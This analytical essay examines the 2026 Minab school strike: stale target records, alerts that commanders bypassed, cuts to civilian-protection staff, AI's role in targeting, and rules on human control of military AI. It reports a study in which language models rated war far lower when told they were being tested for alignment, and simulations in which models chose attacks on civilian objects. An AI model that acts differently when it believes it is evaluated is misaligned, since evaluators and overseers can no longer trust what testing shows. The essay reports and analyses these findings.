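Anyone can check the evidence that the building changed. Satellite images show it on the same grounds as the base in 2013. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence separated the two by 2016 and that the watchtowers near the building were gone by then or later. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters found dozens of photos of the pupils online (*Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*, 2026).

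Accounts of what went wrong inside the US military come from anonymous officials. The Times' sources said that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had coded the building as a military target in the information it passed to Central Command, which ran the war. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that this did not become widely enough known among intelligence and military staffs. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that the analyst flagged the changes in 2019 and that systems did not exchange information. The people who developed targets therefore worked from the older classification.

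The two target databases, MIDB and MARS, also contained warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNN report from 7 July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and approved the strikes. Neither CNN nor the Associated Press names the officer who approved the strike on the school.

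In this account, Pentagon leaders pressed subordinates for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets, because those most directly threatened US forces. This was a reasonable way to divide scarce time, but many lower-priority records, including the school's, were still out of date when the attack began, some by a decade.

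Analysts could have left these sites for later. Schmitt and Schauss propose requiring more certainty for less valuable targets, but the commanders reportedly accepted the most doubt about the sites they considered least important. Under the Pentagon's 2016 standards, staff were also supposed to remove a target from the list when its intelligence was too old.

### Fewer people to check

Politico (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile cut the staff working on civilian protection from 200 to fewer than 40, although Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that they were critical to preventing harm before strikes. ProPublica reports that Hegseth had asked the top commanders for their views, expecting them to agree that the civilian protection programme was "woke".

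The affected offices included the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had been helping to update no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told the Associated Press that this work stopped after the cuts. He also said people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), he called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", but added that relying on outdated imagery was common.

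Bryant's remarks make it hard to blame the cuts alone. The analyst's finding went unnoticed from about 2019, before the programme began, through the period when the programme was fully staffed. The cuts removed people who might have corrected the record in the final year, but nobody knows whether they would have got to the Minab entry. A stronger argument against the cuts is that the Pentagon reduced the number of people checking target lists shortly before it greatly increased the number of targets.

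### What part did AI play?

Many critics blamed AI at first. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the base would have been a planned target from a list the United States had built over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks an AI system would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

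In September, Bloomberg reported findings from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter that opposes the Trump administration, says the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline goes further than the reported findings, which list AI as one cause among several and which the Pentagon has not published. In March, Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, citing the investigation.

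The two accounts may both be true. The wrong label reportedly came from the DIA's target coding, and an analyst had noticed the error years before the war, so there is little reason to think that software mistook a school for a base in 2026. But software may have quickly carried the old label from a record to a ranked list to a strike plan, and officers may have assumed that someone had checked it. That would be overreliance on AI, even though the original error was human.

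Determining whether this happened would require knowing whether the school was among the targets that Claude suggested and whether staff ran an automated check of the surroundings. Neither fact is public. "Overreliance" might also mean that commanders expected Maven to replace some of the people who used to review targets, or that they planned for more targets than anyone could verify because the system was fast. These problems would call for different remedies.

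Albergotti's point about the internet search is correct but incomplete, because a program can search only the sources people have connected it to. A search of the DIA's records alone would have returned a naval facility, while one that included the 2019 note or the school's website would probably have raised an alarm. By 2026, language models could have searched public sources for every target on the list at little cost. If the reports are right, the military used AI to find targets faster but did not use it enough to check them.

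Opinio Juris is less concerned with any single error than with routine use of such software, which it argues can make civilian harm start to seem normal. One strike cannot prove this, but Feinberg extended Maven to all the services before the Pentagon had published its findings on Minab, which suggests that the strike did little to slow Maven's adoption.

### Where a person could have caught the error

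At most steps somebody could have found out that the building was a school:

| Step | What there was to notice | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target record | A fence, public entrances and a sports field | An analyst noticed, but the finding did not reach target developers |
| Keeping the no-strike list | The school's website and photos | The list was out of date, and work on it stopped |
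| Responding to the database alerts | A warning to update the record before use | Senior commanders bypassed it |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | Recent images that differed from old ones | Unclear whether anyone compared them |
| Launch | Parents arriving to collect children | No public account says that anyone was watching |

The first two steps required people to classify the building and pass on the result, while the third only required them to follow a rule. The databases had correctly flagged the record as out of date, and people with authority overrode the warning. In Kunduz and Kabul, someone could have prevented the strike by departing from the expected course, whereas in Minab commanders departed from the procedure by removing a safeguard. A program that blocked a target until an analyst had updated its record would probably have protected the school better than the officers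 who were free to decide.

Such a block would stop some strikes that cannot wait for a new image. The rules already allow exceptions when troops are under fire, though nobody was taking fire from the school. A program could also allow exceptions if an officer gave a reason for that particular target.

The final review was the last good opportunity to catch the error. Albergotti writes that reviewers would normally look at planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But without older images beside the new ones, they had little reason to doubt the record. If the software had compared images of every target with an old record, reviewers would only have had to judge the changes it found.

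CNN's report describes a suitable image from December 2025 that shows many people apparently playing in the schoolyard. Even if the satellite took it on 1 December, it would have been 89 days old on the day of the strike, just inside the 90-day limit in the 2015 version of the US method for estimating civilian casualties. Nobody has said publicly whether the analysts working on the target had seen the image, or whether they knew to look for a fence.

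At their usual pace of about twenty targets in ten working days, the intelligence agencies would have needed fifty batches to vet a thousand targets, which no staff could manage in the last days before a war. But comparing a target record with a recent image is a smaller task. If it took an hour per target, 25 analysts could check a thousand targets in a 40-hour week. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began, so the shortage of time was largely of their own making. They may have needed surprise against missile launchers and aircraft, but they could have delayed striking a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade.

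Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, sees a tension between the speed that AI offers and the need to study who lives around a target. In the Iran war, for example, software shortened the steps of finding, ranking and planning, so the slower human checks held up the process. A command can respond by adding analysts or accepting fewer targets, but according to CNN's sources, the commanders in that war bypassed the warnings.

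Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right if the reports are accurate, since staff could see in the databases what they still needed to do. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Bill Boothby (2026), an expert on the law of targeting, asks why Iran placed a school next to a military site. Iran may have failed to protect its own civilians, but that would not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

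### A report that stayed with the command

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab by early July, which they said was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

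A US official told CNN that the DIA's review was meant to be replaced by a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command and independent of any agency with a role in the strike. This is a reasonable justification, because the DIA reportedly supplied the wrong label and would have been examining its own work. One of the sources disagreed that one review ruled out the other and thought the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted the President's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

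The investigation was independent, but the headquarters that had carried out the strike controlled the release of its findings. The general reportedly submitted them in April to that headquarters, Central Command, which kept them for further review. Only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and might have avoided similar mistakes. After the Kabul strike in 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from 15 October that officials intended to hold the findings until after the November elections.

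The Pentagon's delay in releasing the report affects accountability and also leaves the public to rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame between intelligence staff, commanders and software. Internal logs could show which person or office let the warnings pass, how many other old records were on the first-day list, and exactly how AI was used.

### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

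A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse for civilians overall. Shabibi tries to answer this question using an earlier case. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that US forces in Somalia received Maven in December 2017 at an airbase where special forces were stationed. Engineers had first trained its programs on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. An official who led Maven's introduction told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

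*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an Intercept article produced with Airwars, compares civilian harm before and after that date. Deaths rose, and Shabibi found no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The comparison is a useful check on promises that AI will protect civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths.

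The main difficulty is that the US government loosened its rules on strikes in the same period. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so strikes there no longer automatically had to meet the 2013 standard of near certainty that no civilian would die. A command with more freedom to strike will probably strike more often and accept more risk each time, with or without new software.

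Total civilian deaths can rise even if strikes become safer on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force carries out 20 strikes in the two years before it gets a new system and 60 in the two years after. If the average number of civilian deaths per strike falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the total still rises from 10 to 18. The software might then have helped lower the rate but also contributed to the higher number of strikes, if it helped staff find the extra targets. The looser rules could also hide a benefit of the software by allowing riskier strikes than before.

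A fairer test would compare strikes made with and without Maven's help in the same months and under the same rules. For that, the military would have to disclose which strikes the system supported, but even the number of such strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

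## Experiments on officers, cadets and language models

Records of real strikes seldom show whether another officer would have decided differently, because each case happens only once. Researchers can find out by giving many people the same case, and have done so for two judgments in the targeting cycle: weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and deciding whether to accept a machine's classification. Others have let language models choose the targets, or have written the law as formulas for software to apply.

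### How far the experts disagree

Adams describes the weighing in a targeting cell. The staff present the target, its value to the operation and the collateral damage estimate. The lawyer repeats the rule against excessive harm, which the commander already knows, and the room falls silent while the commander decides. An observer would not learn how the commander got from the estimate to the decision, or whether a different commander would have made the same one.

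De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliable such decisions are. They questioned experts on the law and morality of war from 11 countries, officers from two countries, and lay people. According to *Study Reveals*, an account by the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers worked, the sample consisted of 289 academics, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens. The participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

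The researchers judged the answers by three criteria. Convergence means that experts who read the same case give similar answers. Sensitivity means that answers change when a relevant fact changes, such as the importance of the target. Robustness means that irrelevant features of the case do not bias the answers.

The experts and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the lay people, and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group's answers converged to a reasonable degree. In an invented example, one officer would accept 3 civilian deaths to destroy a minor depot and 12 to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 80. Both respond correctly to the target's importance, yet the second would accept more deaths for the depot than the first would for the headquarters.

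The Israel Democracy Institute also reports a large gap between the answers of Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped the experts would supply the coefficient for converting a target's military value into a permitted number of casualties, but concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

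The Israeli result is hard to reconcile with the October 2023 order that let officers risk 20 civilians for the lowest-ranking fighters. The two do not strictly conflict, because the order set an upper limit while the survey asked officers for their own judgment. But the survey evidently did not predict which limits the same army would choose after a massacre.

Two studies of lawyers and judges partly support these findings. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave 331 lawyers and legal academics a case about targeted killings of suspected terrorists, and found that their judgments responded to the relevant facts. Van Aaken's *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* studied judges applying the proportionality test of constitutional law, which concerns whether the state restricts a right too much. The wording of a case made little difference to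 their answers. This is a form of robustness, but constitutional judges have precedents and time, and judges who are unaffected by wording can still disagree with one another.

ELAC's *Janina Dill publishes article Inconstant Care* (2022) summarises a study by Dill, Sagan and Valentino of how the public in the United States, Britain and Israel weigh soldiers' safety against civilian lives. Nationalism, and beliefs about whether soldiers had consented to take risks, explained why individuals chose differently. Some of the disagreement may come from the same sources, and more information about the target would not remove it. Officers may reason differently from the public, but they too have views about the risks their soldiers agreed to take.

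Military lawyers could make commanders' decisions more consistent, since they see many more cases than anyone in an experiment. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* cites one who said he had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan. But Cohen (2025), an Army law student writing in the University of Colorado's law review, argues that commanders often ask their lawyers to get them to a "yes" at all costs, and that these commanders have great influence over the lawyers' careers. Questionnaires about imaginary strikes cannot reproduce that pressure.

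### What cadets did with a machine's advice

Identification, unlike proportionality, has a right answer, so an experiment can measure whether people are misled. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public, surveyed in nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

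Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

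The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice when it came | 8.3% | 18.2% |
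| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because only about half of the rounds included wrong advice. On either measure, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or a program made little difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect on the public. An officer who reviews a program's output should, like the cadets, trust the program in proportion to the evidence that it works.

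Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives only limited support to the AI explanation. Only membership in the West Point group significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, while knowledge and experience of AI, trust in AI, and practice scores did not. The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

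Skill at the task may be a simpler explanation. A score of 52 percent on a choice between two answers is almost what guessing would produce, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but this cannot fully separate the effects of skill and training when the groups differ so much. If skill matters, an analyst can resist a program's wrong label only with enough information and time to classify the object without the program's help.

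The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they used only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of all rounds had AI advice. That makes about 519 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer was counted as rejecting correct advice.

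People sometimes reject good advice from a machine. In 1988 the combat system of the US warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

In earlier work, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found that people changed a decision to kill after a robot gave them random advice. The advice at West Point was also right only about half the time, so cadets lost nothing by ignoring it. Military systems should be much more accurate, but a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of automation bias with a program that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a long run of correct names may therefore be less likely to catch the next wrong one.

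The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer faces this risk when an automated search for schools and clinics finds none, but the participants had no comparable task.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also warns that states may come to treat a program's probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment. A well-trained cadet would not necessarily prevent this, because comparing a wing with a picture can expose a wrong identification but cannot show whether 15 deaths are excessive.

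### Language models in simulated command

Some planned military software would recommend actions as well as identify objects. Under Thunderforge, a US programme that began in 2025, companies are building a system that uses language models to draft operation plans and orders and test them in simulated war games. Drinkall (2025) examined what publicly available models do when they choose the attacks themselves, in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*.

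Language models played nations in a military crisis and chose actions from a fixed catalogue over several turns. Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions of the world, using the models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Four measures describe the choices:

- The civilian target rate measures attacks on civilian objects, which the law forbids.
- The dual-use target rate measures attacks on dual-use objects. Some of these are lawful, so a high rate is a warning sign and not proof of a violation.
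- The mean simulated casualty value is the average civilian harm attached to a model's chosen attacks.
- The maximum simulated casualty value records the worst attack a model was willing to choose.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with a mean casualty value of 28.4. The figures for Gemini 2.5 were 0.90 and 17.6. Across the models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns.

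Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. This is a fair reading of a nearly fourfold difference in civilian strikes. On this reading, buying a model sets a value in advance, as the 10 percent limit in the US casualty tables does. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because the models may have become more tolerant of harm or the simulated wars may have become more desperate. A group of officers playing the same crisis would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

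The study does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and all three models are now old. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The decision was whether to start a war, which is made far above the level of any targeting cell. The result still matters for any attempt to certify a model by testing it.

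Each model played a national leader who had to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to order a war. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

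The added sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it.

Most of this change came from the models giving less weight to the reasons for war, rather than more weight to civilian harm. After Chupilkin corrected for the generally lower ratings, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations. The effect of a high number of civilian victims rose only from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

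A military that tested a model with prompts that looked like a safety test could therefore approve it based on weights the model would not apply in use. The sentence was unusually blunt, and the words "low" and "high" cannot show how a model would respond to 5 deaths rather than 50. People also behave differently under observation, and the officers in the proportionality study knew they were answering researchers. But an army can usually compare an officer's exam results with years of their decisions.

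### A formula for every legal test

A formal model would avoid this instability, because it applies the same rule every time. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outline a system that puts every legal test in the targeting cycle into software. They aim to show that, from a programmer's point of view, software could apply rules such as proportionality, which many critics say is impossible.

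The system first lists the possible attacks and predicts their results. It assigns each attack two numbers, one for military advantage and one for expected civilian harm, and then runs the tests. An attack passes the proportionality test if

civilian harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

where p is the limit beyond which harm is excessive. To minimise harm, the system prefers the attack with the lowest ratio. If two targets offer a similar advantage, it picks the one that endangers fewer civilians. Other filters remove attacks that a treaty forbids or that would not achieve the commander's goals. The system ranks whatever remains by military advantage.

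Suppose the expected harm from striking the warehouse is 8 and the threshold p is 0.5. If the military advantage is 20, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.4 and the strike is legal. If the advantage is 14, the ratio is 0.57 and the strike is illegal. The result depends on the values assigned to the advantage and to p.

The model takes these judgments as given:

| Input | Source in the model | Kind of judgment |
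|---|---|---|
| What the target is | Sensors, intelligence and recognition software | Classifying |
| How much military advantage or civilian harm a result represents | Software that learns from numbers that people assign to sample results | Weighing |
| The limit p | Given, with no method for choosing it | Weighing, in the form of a value set in advance |
| The minimum results a commander wants | The commander's thresholds | Setting a value in advance |
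| Whether two advantages are "similar" | Given, with no margin defined | Weighing |

The limit p is the coefficient that Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his colleagues had hoped to get from experts. The people who score the sample results would face the same problem as the participants in that study. If half of them score the repair shop at 10 and half at 30, the software will learn a value close to 20, which none of them chose. Because Americans and non-Americans gave different answers in the study, the learned value would also depend on how many of each the army hired.

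Kwik and colleagues run the legal tests as explicit rules that a reviewer can inspect, but allow recognition and scoring to run on neural networks, which are much harder to inspect. They defend this design because the law sets no rigid standard for how a commander estimates advantage and harm. A reviewer can therefore easily check the arithmetic but not the scores, which contain most of the judgment. The US casualty worksheet has the same weakness.

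The formulas also determine choices that the law leaves to the commander. Suppose a daytime strike would bring an advantage of 100 and a harm of 8, while a strike at dawn would bring 20 and 2. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.08 and 0.10, so the system picks the daytime strike and accepts four times the harm. A commander might agree, but the law requires the commander to judge whether giving up that much advantage is feasible, and the system compares only the ratios. The rule for choosing between two targets is also faulty as printed, because it selects the second target whenever their advantages differ, however many civilians the strike would endanger.

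Nobody has tested the system, and its designers call their aim exploratory. They accept that some functions, such as telling fighters from civilians, may remain very difficult. The model is still useful as a list of the information a lawful automated system would need, and it shows that putting the law into code does not supply the missing numbers.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated an hour in which an operator and an AI program jointly assess a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospital data links. No people took part, and the researchers set the starting values themselves, such as 0.50 for the operator's expertise and 0.40 for trust in the AI. For the first half hour the simulated team kept a lawful balance. Trust then collapsed under uncertainty, the AI lost its delegated authority, and the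 military advantage turned negative. The advantage turned negative because the equations assume that it depends partly on the AI's authority.

In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis trained programs to classify strikes using rules taken from experts, once counting psychological harm as collateral damage and once excluding it. The software can compute either version, but a person has to decide which harms count.

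### What the scenarios leave out

Scenarios leave out most of the context that gives a target its value. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that a commander may judge a strike as part of a whole attack, such as a series of simultaneous strikes on the enemy's communications, and must judge it by the circumstances at the time. Participants who read about a single headquarters have to imagine the rest of the campaign, and they will imagine it differently. This may account for some of the disagreement in the proportionality study, and officers who had attended the same briefings might agree more.

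Scenarios also remove uncertainty that would make officers in real operations disagree more. A researcher can give an estimate of civilian deaths that every participant accepts. In Mosul the commander did not know about the civilians in the house, and in the dispute over Mullah Omar a colonel and a lawyer disagreed about who was a civilian.

The most serious omission in the published experiments is that participants could not depart from the procedure. They mostly rated, identified or chose, and could not order a newer image, ask soldiers where the neighbours had gone, or wait until morning. When the cadets' advisers were unavailable, the experiment moved on to the next aircraft. These studies therefore did not measure how often people delay an attack because they doubt an accepted identification, as somebody needed to do in Uruzgan and Kabul.

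Researchers could fairly easily give officers a plausible target with one detail that does not fit, let them delay at some disadvantage to the mission, and record who does. If they used a real strike cell, with a lawyer and a senior officer present, they could also see whether the doubts of junior staff reach the person who decides.

### Fixed rules, or no answer to compute?

The disagreement among experts can be an argument for replacing their judgment with a rule. If one commander would accept 3 civilian deaths for a repair shop and another 20, whether the family living behind it survives may depend on who is on duty. A fixed limit would treat like cases alike, commanders would know it in advance, and investigators could check whether they had kept to it. Expertise is a weak reason to let commanders decide freely when lawyers, philosophers and officers all fail to agree. JURIST's *Gaza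 Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) notes that some military manuals already offer maximum ratios, but says a generally valid quota is impossible.

But somebody has to choose the limit, and the experts who disagree about cases will disagree about that too. A rule can also make decisions consistent but wrong. The Israeli limit of 20 reduced the differences between officers by allowing all of them to accept a great deal of harm. A limit that counts only casualties also ignores the target's value, which influenced the officers in the experiment.

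The other explanation is that "excessive" has no single correct value for a rule to capture. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* argues that the core of the principle is an instruction to weigh things that share no common measure, and that people wrongly treat it as a calculation. The sensitivity results support this view. The experts understood the principle and reacted properly to the facts but still gave different answers, so their disagreement does not seem to be a mistake that training could correct.

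Disagreement alone does not prove that a proportionality question has no single right answer, since doctors also disagree about diagnoses that have one. Even without a single right answer, not every answer is acceptable, so JURIST goes too far in writing that proportionality lies completely in the eye of the interpreter. The reasonable commander test still rules out extremes, such as accepting 8 deaths to destroy two wrecked vehicles.

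An experiment could help to decide between the two explanations. Researchers could give officers the same case twice, some weeks apart and with the details disguised. If officers often contradicted themselves, much of the spread would be random inconsistency, which a rule would remove with little loss. If each officer gave a stable answer that differed from the others', the spread would reflect different values, and a rule would merely impose one set of them. The gap between Americans and non-Americans, which appeared among both academics and officers, suggests that at least part of the spread comes from stable differences.

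If this is right, fixed rules are still useful as triggers for a second opinion and in the steps before the weighing. Officers who cannot agree whether 8 deaths are excessive can usually agree whether anyone has looked at a recent image. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the study that, since nobody agrees on how many deaths are excessive, armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* similarly argues that attackers must exhaust the duties of care and precaution before and during the weighing.

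*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), which examines the philosophical implications of the experiment, doubts that the principle of proportionality can guide real decisions and turns to virtue ethics, which evaluates conduct by the character it expresses. This approach suits the targeting cell, where much depends on the character of the person deciding. But an army cannot easily assess character, so it would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often a commander refuses a strike and why.

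Statman thinks the results offer little practical guidance but are valuable for teaching officers. An officer who would accept 40 deaths where most colleagues would accept 5 may have a good reason, and it is better to explain that reason in a class exercise than at an inquiry.

Without an agreed answer on whether harm is excessive, an evaluator cannot score a language model's accuracy on that question. The evaluator can only check whether the model's answers fall within the range that officers give, and that range was wide in the experiment.

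## What rules on human control ask for, tested against the steps

Rules can require a person to decide whether civilian harm is excessive, even though officers and lawyers disagree about the answer. Most of the rules that governments and campaigners have proposed for military AI similarly give a person a role without specifying what that person should decide. Their effect depends on when in the targeting cycle the person acts and how much other people or programs have already determined.

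### The wording of the main demands

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not require a human in the loop. An officer may exercise the judgment beforehand, by deciding when and where to launch, and American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon. The Pentagon was still using the definitions in the 2023 version in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them because people cannot agree on what counts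 as an autonomous weapon.

The directive covers how engineers design a class of weapons and how officers launch them. Software that suggests a target to an officer appears to fall outside the definition, because the officer formally selects the target.

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks, so a commander who approved fifty targets with one signature would probably not meet that requirement. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control for its AI.

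Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. The experts' December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is meant to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The draft would also bar states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

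In March 2026 the draft applied to systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. A system must do all three to be covered, so a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own might escape the rule if an analyst has already identified the target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that some delegations had raised this worry and that the chair added a subparagraph to address it. The chair also moved the phrase on human judgment and control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This made it a more definite duty, but one that does not cover decision-support systems.

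The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the delegations' statements give reason to ask. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new phrase, "control and human judgment", because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript). Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control "at every phase" of a weapon's use (separate United Nations transcript).

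On 21 November, after five days of talks, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) calls this well short of the binding ban that many wanted, and reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on one. The United States and Russia were among the reluctant states, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision concerns autonomous weapons, so it does not change the rules for software like Lavender or Maven, which passes its output to a person. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what the talks could do about algorithmic warfare in general.

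The United States and China reached a broader and vaguer understanding the same month. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) gives China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version covers every step at which forces use AI, from drafting a target folder to release, but it requires almost nothing at any of them because a person can be involved in a decision by clicking a button.

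A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved the same dividing line as the UN talks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was used in Maven, refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The weapons exclusion covered systems that select and attack targets with nobody in the loop, so it did not apply to the roughly 1,000 targets that Claude reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war, which officers approved.

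US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

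| Demand | What it covers | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design and launch of weapons that select their own targets | Target lists, validation, casualty estimates |
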